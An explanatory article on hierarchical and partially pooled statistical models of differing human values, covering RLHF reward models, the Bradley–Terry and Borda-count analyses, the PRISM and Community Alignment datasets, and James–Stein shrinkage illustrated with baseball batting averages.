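# Hierarchical models of individual differences in human values

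## Learning values from people who differ

A hierarchical model of human values is a statistical model that uses people's judgments to estimate both what a population wants overall and how each person in it differs from the rest. Researchers fit such models to moral judgments and to the feedback that developers use to train AI systems, both of which come from people who disagree. In late 2023, for example, three participants in a study each asked a chatbot "Does God exist?" and got the one-word reply "yes". On a scale from 1 to 100, one participant scored the reply 71 and the other two scored it 17. The scores come from PRISM, a collection of human feedback that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

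A developer who wants to train a chatbot on these scores must decide how to handle the 54-point gap between the first two people. The average of all three scores is 35, a score none of them gave. Treating the three people separately avoids this problem, but participants scored only about fifty replies each on average, too few to show on their own what any one person wants. A hierarchical model uses everybody's answers to estimate what people tend to want and how widely they vary, then combines that estimate with each person's few answers to infer what that person wants. The people whose choices, ratings or judgments supply the data are called evaluators.

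### From judgments to a reward model

Most chatbot developers collect judgments like these for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators see two or more replies to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores how good a reply is, so that the preferred replies tend to score higher than the others. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies.

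The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has served to rank sports teams as well as chatbots. It assumes that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 3 gives A a 0.95 chance of winning.

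Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The reward model, normally a neural network, starts with poor scores and computes a probability for each recorded choice. If an evaluator picked B when the model had given B only a 27 per cent chance, the fitting procedure raises B's score and lowers A's. If the evaluator picked A, it makes a smaller change the other way. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a reply usually appears in only one comparison. Its score therefore can't be estimated from its own wins and losses, as a football team's can. The network instead learns which features of a text go with winning, which also lets it score replies that no evaluator has seen.

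The same methods can use ratings once they are converted to comparisons. If one evaluator rates two replies 71 and 40, the developer can record a win for the first. This discards the strength of the preference, and the developer cannot recover the ratings from the comparisons afterwards. Small gaps may mean nothing, so Kirk and colleagues recommend counting gaps below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties.

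The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify where the randomness in people's choices comes from. In the interpretation that Sun and colleagues call canonical, every reply has one true score, each evaluator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference in bias between two replies is an independent draw from a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model.) This interpretation treats an evaluator's choices as unrelated chance events, even if that evaluator marks down religious replies every time. But the formula is also compatible with giving each evaluator a separate set of scores and applying Bradley–Terry person by person, as a hierarchical model does.

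### Why evaluators give different answers

The three people who asked about God may have rated the reply differently for several reasons. Perhaps one believes in God and the others do not, in which case all three may have rated the reply for accuracy and disagreed only about a fact. Perhaps they differ in values, and one likes a direct answer to a direct question while another thinks a machine should not make pronouncements on faith, a view believers can hold too. The person who gave a 17 might also be a harsh rater who would give any one-word reply that score. Some of the gap may be choice noise, the variation in a person's answers that does not come from stable values or beliefs, such as a careless movement of the slider.

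PRISM provides a rough estimate of how much of such a gap comes from careless scoring. In 40 cases, at least two participants scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. In 44 cases, a single participant scored duplicate replies, and those scores differed by less than 6 points on average, with a median of 1. Careless scoring therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement between people. But the duplicates nearly always appeared side by side, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same person would have given the same score a month later.

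Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on six decades of survey research suggesting that many people's answers do not reflect stable opinions. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several political issues people's answers at one time correlated only weakly with their answers at another, as if many had no opinion to report. Later work found that people formed preferences on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" led to different choices. In their own experiments on PRISM and a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Inconsistency does not prove that those evaluators' answers were empty, however, because someone whose judgment depends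 on context can also look inconsistent.

People also differ in how they use the rating scale, which makes it harder to infer values from scores. Kirk and colleagues imagine an optimist who scores two replies in the seventies and a pessimist who scores the same two at 20 or below. The pessimist may simply use the slider differently, or may come from a community that current chatbots serve badly, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Eight PRISM participants gave the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100, a spread that seems unlikely to reflect a clash of values. Asking people to compare replies removes part of the problem, because even a harsh rater has to choose one, but the choice doesn't show whether they disliked every reply.

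Comparisons between responses cannot separate people's factual beliefs from their values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines a PRISM conversation in which a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. That user might care about truth and safety as much as anyone, yet would consistently reject accurate answers, and a reward model would fit those rejections as if they expressed a value.

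Even a stable preference that does not depend on a mistaken belief is not necessarily a value. A preference ranks particular options in a particular setting, such as two replies to the same prompt, whereas a value is a more general and lasting standard, such as honesty or respect for religious belief. A single value can underlie many preferences, but many other preferences reflect no such standard. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a manual analysis of disagreements in two preference datasets, lists among their causes prompts that left the task open to interpretation, taste in style and format, chatbots' refusals to answer, and errors that are hard to spot or that evaluators weigh differently. Standard RLHF records preferences that arise from these causes in the same way as those that arise from a moral commitment. Inferring values from preferences requires assumptions that go beyond the choices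 themselves.

### Reading one person's answers in the light of everyone's

In Bayesian terms, the prior is what a model assumes about a person's values before using any of that person's answers. The likelihood is how probable the answers would be if the person held a given set of values, and the Bradley–Terry formula can provide it. Combining the two gives the posterior, the revised estimate of the person's values.

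*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one reply offers comfort through faith while another offers it in secular terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of people choose the religious reply with probability 0.8, and the other 70 per cent choose it with probability 0.2. The prior probability that a newcomer belongs to the first group is 0.30. If the newcomer picks the religious reply, the posterior probability is (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2), or 0.63. A second religious choice raises it to 0.87. The prior still affects the estimate after one answer, but it hardly matters after many consistent answers.

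Many models replace the two groups with a continuous range of values. The population distribution is the distribution from which a model assumes each person's values come. A real analyst would probably not know figures like the 30 and 70 per cent above, but with a hierarchical model they do not have to guess the population distribution. The model estimates it from everyone's answers, together with each person's values.

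There are three ways to model the values of a group of evaluators. A pooled model fits one set of values to everyone, regardless of who gave which answer. It has plenty of data, but it blends opposed preferences into a single score. Fitting a separate model to each person preserves their differences, but with twenty comparisons per person it will also treat a lot of noise as part of their values. Partial pooling estimates each person's values from both their own data and the population's, weighted by how informative each is. This pulls individual estimates towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage.

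A partially pooled model gives estimates for both the population and the person, and it can be accurate about one but not the other. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe a case where a model matches a population's even split on a yes-or-no question but predicts "no" for everyone who would say "yes" and "yes" for everyone who would say "no". They add that predicting one user's choices well does not show that a system represents the disagreement among the people around that user.

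### PRISM and Community Alignment

Partial pooling needs data that record who gave each answer, with several answers from each person. Two large public datasets meet that need.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples from Britain and the United States matched to census data. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and described in their own words how an AI should behave. Of these, 1,396 then talked with chatbots, typically in six conversations: two on any subject, two on a topic related to their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface hid the resulting score, from 1 to 100, so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. The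 highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn. Two years later, 530 participants returned for the experiment that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X*.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four replies and were told to go by their own opinion, regardless of what the company might think. The main novelty was the replies. A choice among four replies reveals little about values if they all express much the same outlook, as chatbot replies tend to do by default. When the team sampled four replies in the ordinary way, on average 15 per cent of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional or religious values. Asking a single model to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised the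 figure to 60 per cent, and Community Alignment uses this method.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in five countries |
| Collected | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| Form of answer | Hidden score for each reply | Best of four replies |
| Sets of replies judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median sets per person | 19 | 67 |
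| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Evaluators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so differences between people are confounded with differences between the subjects they raised. Community Alignment showed many prompts to ten or more people each, which allows a cleaner comparison. However, the prompts its team prepared in advance avoided politics, health and human rights, so the cleanest comparisons are missing for the contentious subjects PRISM targeted. Neither dataset is representative of humanity. PRISM's sample skews White, Western and educated, and Community Alignment screened its annotators for some command of English.

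### What 1,500 people asked for

The survey answers in PRISM show more directly how far people differ. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded all 1,500 descriptions of how an AI should behave for the values respondents wanted or rejected. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 per cent, followed by a value combining helpfulness, friendliness and care at 23 per cent, and usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each.

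These shares are better evidence of what came to mind than of what people would refuse. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. When participants in PRISM's survey directly rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The coding also required judgment, and two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

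Explicit opposition is better evidence than silence, because people who don't mention a trait haven't necessarily rejected it. Of the 15 per cent who brought up human-like behaviour, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent did not. Supporters asked for warmth and empathy, while opponents found a chatbot that sounds human "very creepy". Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent were against, often because they saw guardrails as censorship. A chatbot that behaves the same way with everyone will therefore disappoint some people on both traits.

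People can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. Among those who wanted truthfulness, some asked for every side of a question, some for the consensus of experts, and some for facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one evaluator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each evaluator can answer consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. Many requests also came with conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked", and simply choosing between two replies cannot record them.

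Demographics explain only a little of this variety. In exploratory regressions, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness and care, and people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. With gaps this small, most of the disagreement is between people in the same demographic group.

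## What one pooled model learns when evaluators disagree

A pooled model gives each reply a single score, so training has to settle every disagreement between evaluators. It does this by a definite rule, even if the developer never considered which rule to use.

Suppose evaluators compare two replies, A and B. Sixty per cent prefer A by 3 units of utility, the Bradley–Terry model's measure of how much a person wants an option. The other 40 per cent prefer B by 10 units. Under Bradley–Terry, someone in the majority picks A 95 per cent of the time, and someone in the minority almost never does, so about 57 per cent of all answers favour A (0.60 × 0.953 = 0.572). To match that share, the pooled model puts A ahead by ln(0.572 / 0.428), or about 0.29 units. But B's average utility is 2.2 units higher than A's (0.60 × 3 − 0.40 × 10 = −2.2).

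The two results differ because once a person's preference is clear, their choices reveal little about how strong it is. If the minority preferred B by only 3 units, A would win 59 per cent of comparisons. Raising that preference to 10 units lowers A's share by just two percentage points, to 57 per cent, and raising it to 100 would lower it hardly any further. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29 units would also choose A 57 per cent of the time, so anonymous answers can't distinguish that population from the divided one, however many are collected.

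Someone could still defend choosing A, since averaging utilities assumes that different people's units are comparable. But a developer who fits a pooled model gets A without making that argument.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled model does with any number of options. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an evaluator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. The evaluator's identity is hidden context, and so are passing moods and the instructions the evaluator received. They proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison. With n options,

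BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all options b,

where an option counts as beating itself half the time. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below that candidate. Both versions put the candidates in the same order.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons among a finite set of options. It also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, that the same population of evaluators judges every pair, and that the reward model can give each option any score. The training objective includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. In practice, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, a reward model is trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and has to generalise across prompts. The theorem therefore describes an idealised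 limit, and an actual reward model may rank some replies differently.

The proof itself is short. At the best solution, a small change to any one score no longer improves the fit. Each score r(a) then satisfies

λr(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b),

where σ is the logistic function and λ sets the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is the option's actual total of wins, or n times its Borda count. The sum on the left is the total that the model predicts. The whole left-hand side is the same function for every option, and it rises with the option's score. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

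Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is the average percentile at which evaluators place an option among all the options. Strong feelings therefore count for little, because an option at the bottom of someone's list can't go any lower. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American form of aid for low-income students. A few users badly need the information, but pooled training trains the chatbot to leave it out. This insensitivity to strong preferences can also be useful, because a system that followed the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

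With three or more options, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of evaluators rank the options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, with no choice noise. A beats each rival in 60 per cent of comparisons. B beats A in only 40 per cent but always beats C, so it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average and gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits this known weakness of Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

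B's victory depends on how often C, which nobody ranks first, appears in the data. If C made up less than a fifth of the replies instead of a third, A would win even if nobody's preferences changed. Evaluators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who want A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often the choice of options matters in practice. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer, and calculated Borda rankings while varying how often each answer came up in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306 questions, shifting less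 than a quarter of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

The Borda count can also favour an option that few people particularly want. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium summaries, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. They win only 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with each alternative, but a chatbot trained to maximise the Borda count would still move towards them.

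*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes pooled scores as the product of an aggregation rule, which developers set through how they sample comparisons, model the answers and define the training loss. The scores are therefore not a neutral measure of what people want. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs losses that correspond to other voting rules, so a developer could in principle deliberately choose a different rule.

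### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect disagreements that a single score conceals. Their model predicts a spread of scores for each reply. In the simpler version, the spread is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's:

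P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and the spreads together until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. A second version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and learns a probability for each, so it can also represent a reply that people either love or hate. Such a reply loses surprisingly often to poor replies and wins surprisingly often against good ones. No single score fits both patterns, but a wide spread does.

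The test of the method used a dataset in which evaluators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Merging the halves hides which standard the evaluator applied. The test measured the effect with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from hidden context. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the hidden conflict, but their values differed for the same data, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much people disagree.

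They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary pooled model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The distributional models did worse, at 30.5 and 32.1 per cent, when they ranked replies by average score. Ranking replies by the first percentile of their predicted scores, which penalises contested replies, reduced the rates to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent. With this ranking, accuracy at judging helpfulness was about 66 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

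This caution worked because disagreement in the data often meant that a reply was helpful but harmful. It would do damage in other cases. For example, a religious reply to someone grieving may comfort some people but not others, and the same ranking would penalise it because they disagree.

The predicted spread also doesn't identify which evaluators hold which view. The formula treats the draws for two replies, A and B, as independent, so the model can show that people disagree about both but not whether the people who like A also like B. Careless answers can widen the spread, as can differences in values. Even with unlimited data, distributional preference learning wouldn't reveal what a particular person wants, because it ignores which answers came from the same person.

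### Recovering the average from anonymous answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, looked for a way to make a pooled model follow average utility. They first examined whose preferences ordinary training discounts. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of individual preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first of two replies. An undecided person has a weight of 0.25, while someone who makes every choice with 95 per cent certainty has one of about 0.05.

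Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, people with the firmest preferences still influence training, although the paper concludes that training ignores them. As a person's preferences become very strong, the person's weight shrinks about as fast as the preferences grow, so their influence levels off instead of disappearing.

They propose changing the training loss. The ordinary loss rewards the model for predicting the probability of each answer. The sign estimator's loss counts only how many answers the model's ranking gets wrong, so minimizing it favors ranking each pair as the majority does. In the three-option example above, the sign estimator would rank A first, whereas ordinary training puts B first.

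The majority's choice has the higher average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Symmetry means that for each person whose preference for A over B is two units stronger than average, another person's is two units weaker. The answers then split evenly if A and B have equal average utility, and A wins a majority if its average utility is higher. Economists commonly model differences in taste with normal distributions, which satisfy this assumption. The opening example doesn't satisfy it because the minority feels more strongly than the majority. The sign estimator would also choose A in that example.

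The test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, created by giving a language model, GPT-4o-mini, summaries of real people's answers to a long survey. These simulated evaluators judged 43,834 pairs of replies. Rankings from ordinary training differed from rankings by average utility on 12 to 13 per cent of pairs, compared with just under 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also outperformed a method that used evaluators' identities to sort them into groups. However, the simulated people had fairly similar preferences. For a given pair of replies, two of them differed by only 10 percentage points on average in their probability of preferring the first. The method also needs a lot of data. The upper bound on its error falls with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

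Shirali and colleagues prove limits on any attempt to serve different types of user with a single policy, meaning one rule for choosing replies. Choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score of one type of user wouldn't change that type's predicted choices, but it could change which type counts as the worst off. Data on choices therefore can't determine which policy maximises the lowest type's score. Among the ways of combining scores that Shirali and colleagues consider, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they take the plain average as the natural choice.

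They also prove that no method can always learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Standard methods can't even estimate how much users differ over a pair. Recording which answers came from the same person allows an approximate correction. This requires only linking two answers, not collecting names or demographic profiles.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues found a loss of this kind that learns the right policy when every type of user judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They also proved that, with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, every direct loss that learns the right policy must discard the pairs on which types disagree. Their practical alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and average the scores. This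 uses all the data, but it requires more computing and enough answers from each type.

### Training on feedback from different groups

The theory treats types of user as given. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the feedback comes from actual social groups. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–reply pairs. Raters gave different scores to the same reply in 85 per cent of cases.

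Some ratings differed by the evaluator's gender, political views or race. Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies, and two human experts checked a sample of 50, with a reported agreement of 85 per cent. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Training on liberal rather than conservative feedback raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and White rather than Black feedback raised it by 0.046. These effects, which Ali and colleagues describe as roughly 3 to 5 percentage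 points, were statistically significant but fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training.

These results show that the choice of evaluators affects a model's behaviour, but not that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini judged the models, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal raters. A Black or conservative judge might have ranked the same models differently.

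The way the team handled disagreement had larger effects:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries information. That is plausible, but requiring full agreement also threw away most of the data, which would weaken training even if the disagreement were pure noise. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the number of training examples can't be the whole explanation. Keeping every rating is still a form of pooling, because the model gets no information about which ratings came from the same person.

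Much of the disagreement remains when evaluators are separated by group. Within each group, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained only on women's ratings, or only on conservatives', still pools ratings from people who often disagree.

### When pooling is good enough

Pooling works well when people's preferences differ only slightly. If the preferences in the opening example were a tenth as strong, 60 per cent of people would favour A by 0.3 units and 40 per cent would favour B by 1. A would then win only 45 per cent of comparisons, and the pooled model would put B ahead by 0.19, close to the true average lead of 0.22. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences, so how often people choose each option still reflects how strongly they prefer it.

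Pooling also works when the differences are mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Lapses of attention may come close to meeting these conditions. Religious disagreement doesn't, because it affects judgments of some replies far more than others and pushes the same person's answers in a consistent direction.

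When everyone agrees on a comparison, pooling preserves the shared judgment. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives this from the Borda result and uses it to show how a pooled model can learn a safety standard that people share despite their other differences. Even substantial disagreement may leave most rankings unchanged. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a standard dataset with three invented types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model matched the average of the three on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and training on answers that all three types shared raised this to 93.9 per cent. A developer might reasonably consider that gain too small to justify a more complicated model.

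Pooling also protects privacy, because it needs no personal identifiers. A file that links one person's judgments about religion, politics and grief can reveal a great deal about them, even without a name. Many existing datasets are anonymous anyway, or contain too few answers from each person to fit individual models.

Other measurements can supply some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate average preferences from anonymous choices and the time each choice took, assuming people decide faster when they feel more strongly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies asking the same person to make the same comparison several times, which shows how consistently they choose and so how strong their preference is. Both approaches aim to improve the estimate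 of the average and aren't designed to tell a developer what a particular user wants.

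## How partial pooling estimates each person

An analyst can estimate what a particular user wants with a hierarchical model, which describes how values vary across a population and how a person's values lead to their answers. The analyst fits the model to people's answers to infer both each person's values and how values vary across the population.

### The levels of the model

Suppose a developer wants to know how much each evaluator likes a warm tone. Let θ_j be how much a warm tone raises evaluator j's score for a reply. If two replies differ only in tone, then under the Bradley–Terry model evaluator j picks the warm one with probability σ(θ_j), where σ is the logistic function. An evaluator with θ_j = 0 is indifferent, one with θ_j = 2 picks the warm reply 88 per cent of the time, and one who finds warmth in a machine creepy has a negative θ_j.

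At the bottom level of the model, then, answers depend on a person's parameters. One level up, those parameters come from the population distribution, which in the simplest case is Normal with mean μ and variance t²:

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, t²)

The difference θ_j − μ is evaluator j's individual deviation. The analyst doesn't know μ or t either, so both have priors at the top level. Bayes' rule combines the three levels into a joint posterior, which covers the population and all J evaluators at once:

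p(μ, t, θ_1, …, θ_J | y) ∝ p(μ, t) × ∏_j p(θ_j | μ, t) × ∏_j ∏_i p(y_ji | θ_j)

Here y_ji is evaluator j's i-th answer, y is the full set of answers, and ∏ denotes a product over all evaluators or all answers. The symbol ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The factor p(μ, t) is the prior for the population's mean and spread. An analyst might use it to rule out absurd values, such as an average effect of 5 units, which would mean the average person picked the warm reply 99 per cent of the time. The factor p(θ_j | μ, t) is the probability of finding a person like j in a population with that mean and spread, so it is small for anyone far from the mean. The last factor, p(y_ji | θ_j), is the likelihood of each answer given the values of the person who gave it.

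Other people's answers don't appear in evaluator j's likelihood. They affect the estimate of θ_j only through μ and t, so an analyst who already knew μ and t exactly would learn nothing about j from anyone else's answers. The model also gives everyone the same population distribution, so before anyone answers, its estimate is the same for every evaluator.

A practical model has many parameters per person, perhaps one each for warmth, length, directness and religious content. The population distribution then includes correlations between these parameters as well as their variances. If people who like warm replies also tend to like long ones, an evaluator's answers about warmth will shift the estimate of the reply length they prefer.

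### How much weight a person's own answers get

The effect of the population on one person's estimate is easiest to see when everything is Normal. Summarise the person's answers in a raw estimate x, the value of θ that fits those answers best, and suppose that x equals the true θ plus a Normal error with variance V. For fixed μ and t², the logarithm of the person's part of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

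−(x − θ)² / 2V − (θ − μ)² / 2t²

The first term penalises values of θ far from the person's own answers, and the second penalises values far from the population mean. At the best compromise a small change in θ makes no difference to the total, so

(x − θ) / V = (θ − μ) / t²

Solving for θ gives the partially pooled estimate:

θ̂ = w·x + (1 − w)·μ, where w = t² / (t² + V)

The weight w on the person's own data is the variance between people divided by the total variance in the raw estimates. The posterior is Normal, so its peak is also its mean. Its variance is wV, which is always smaller than V.

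For example, an evaluator might have a raw estimate of 2.0 in a population with a mean of 0.5 and a t² of 0.25. If V is 1.0, then w is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the partially pooled estimate is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If V is 0.05, then w is 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, and the partially pooled estimate is 1.75. The raw estimate predicts that the evaluator will pick the warm reply 88 per cent of the time. The partially pooled estimates predict 69 per cent with the imprecise data and 85 per cent with the precise data.

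The estimate drops as far as it does, from 2.0 to 0.8, because a true value of 2.0 would be rare. It lies three standard deviations above the population mean, and only about one person in 700 would have a value that high or higher. Large errors are much more common. With a V of 1.0, about one raw estimate in six is too high by a full unit or more. A raw estimate of 2.0 is therefore much more likely to come from a person with a moderate liking for warmth whose answers happened to run high than from a person with an extreme liking for it.

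For a preference of about this strength, V is roughly 10 divided by the number of comparisons n, so the two cases correspond to about 10 and 200 comparisons. The weight is then n / (n + 40), which means that the population mean counts for as much as 40 of the person's own comparisons. In a population with ten times the variance, it would count for only 4. The estimates approach those of a pooled model as t² approaches zero, and those of separate fits as t² grows. The data determine where a particular population falls between the two.

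### Why shrinkage lowers total error

Raw estimates vary more than the true values because they also include errors. In the example with a V of 1.0, the true values have a variance of 0.25 and the raw estimates have a variance of 1.25. Many of the highest raw estimates have positive errors, and many of the lowest have negative ones. Pulling all the estimates towards the middle offsets some of this error, lowering the average squared error from 1.0 to 0.2.

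That calculation assumes that people really do come from a Normal population with a known mean and variance. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found that shrinkage can lower total error without any such assumption, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula for it. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, gives a version for at least four unknown quantities, each measured once with a Normal error of variance 1. The formula moves every measurement towards their average by multiplying its distance from the average by

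1 − (N − 3) / S

where N is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared distances. The expected total squared error is then lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true quantities are. They could even have nothing to do with each other. If they are far apart, S is large, the formula hardly moves them, and the gain is tiny.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average after 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The players' overall average was .265, and the formula kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from it. Thurman Munson, who started at .178, got a prediction of .244 and went on to hit .316. On a scale that gives each early average an error variance of about 1, shrinkage cut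 the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01.

Shrinkage gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who started at .400. His shrunken estimate was .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. In the textbook chapter's 1,000 simulations of the early season, which use the players' later averages as their true ability, Clemente's shrunken estimate falls below his true ability every time. Shrinkage increases the typical error for four players, the two best and the two worst.

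Efron and Morris (1977) write that a statistician using Stein's method can expect better predictions "no matter what the true batting abilities of the players may be". This guarantee covers the players' total error, not each player's error. It therefore offers no reassurance to a developer who cares most about the users shrinkage serves worst, who are those whose values really are unusual.

One remedy is to limit how far an estimate can move. Efron and Morris capped the movement at about two-thirds of a standard error, which raised Clemente's estimate to .351. In theory, the cap keeps 80 per cent of the expected reduction in error and cuts the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52. Another remedy is to use better information. A baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league in earlier years and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters.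 The equivalent for evaluators is a model that allows groups to have different averages.

### Estimating the population

Shrinkage needs values for μ and t², and there are two main ways to get them. One, empirical Bayes, estimates μ and t² from the data and then treats the estimates as known. The estimate of t² can simply be the variance of the raw estimates minus their average sampling variance. If those are 1.25 and 1.0, the estimate of t² is 0.25. James and Stein's formula is an empirical Bayes method because it uses the spread of the measurements to determine how far to move them.

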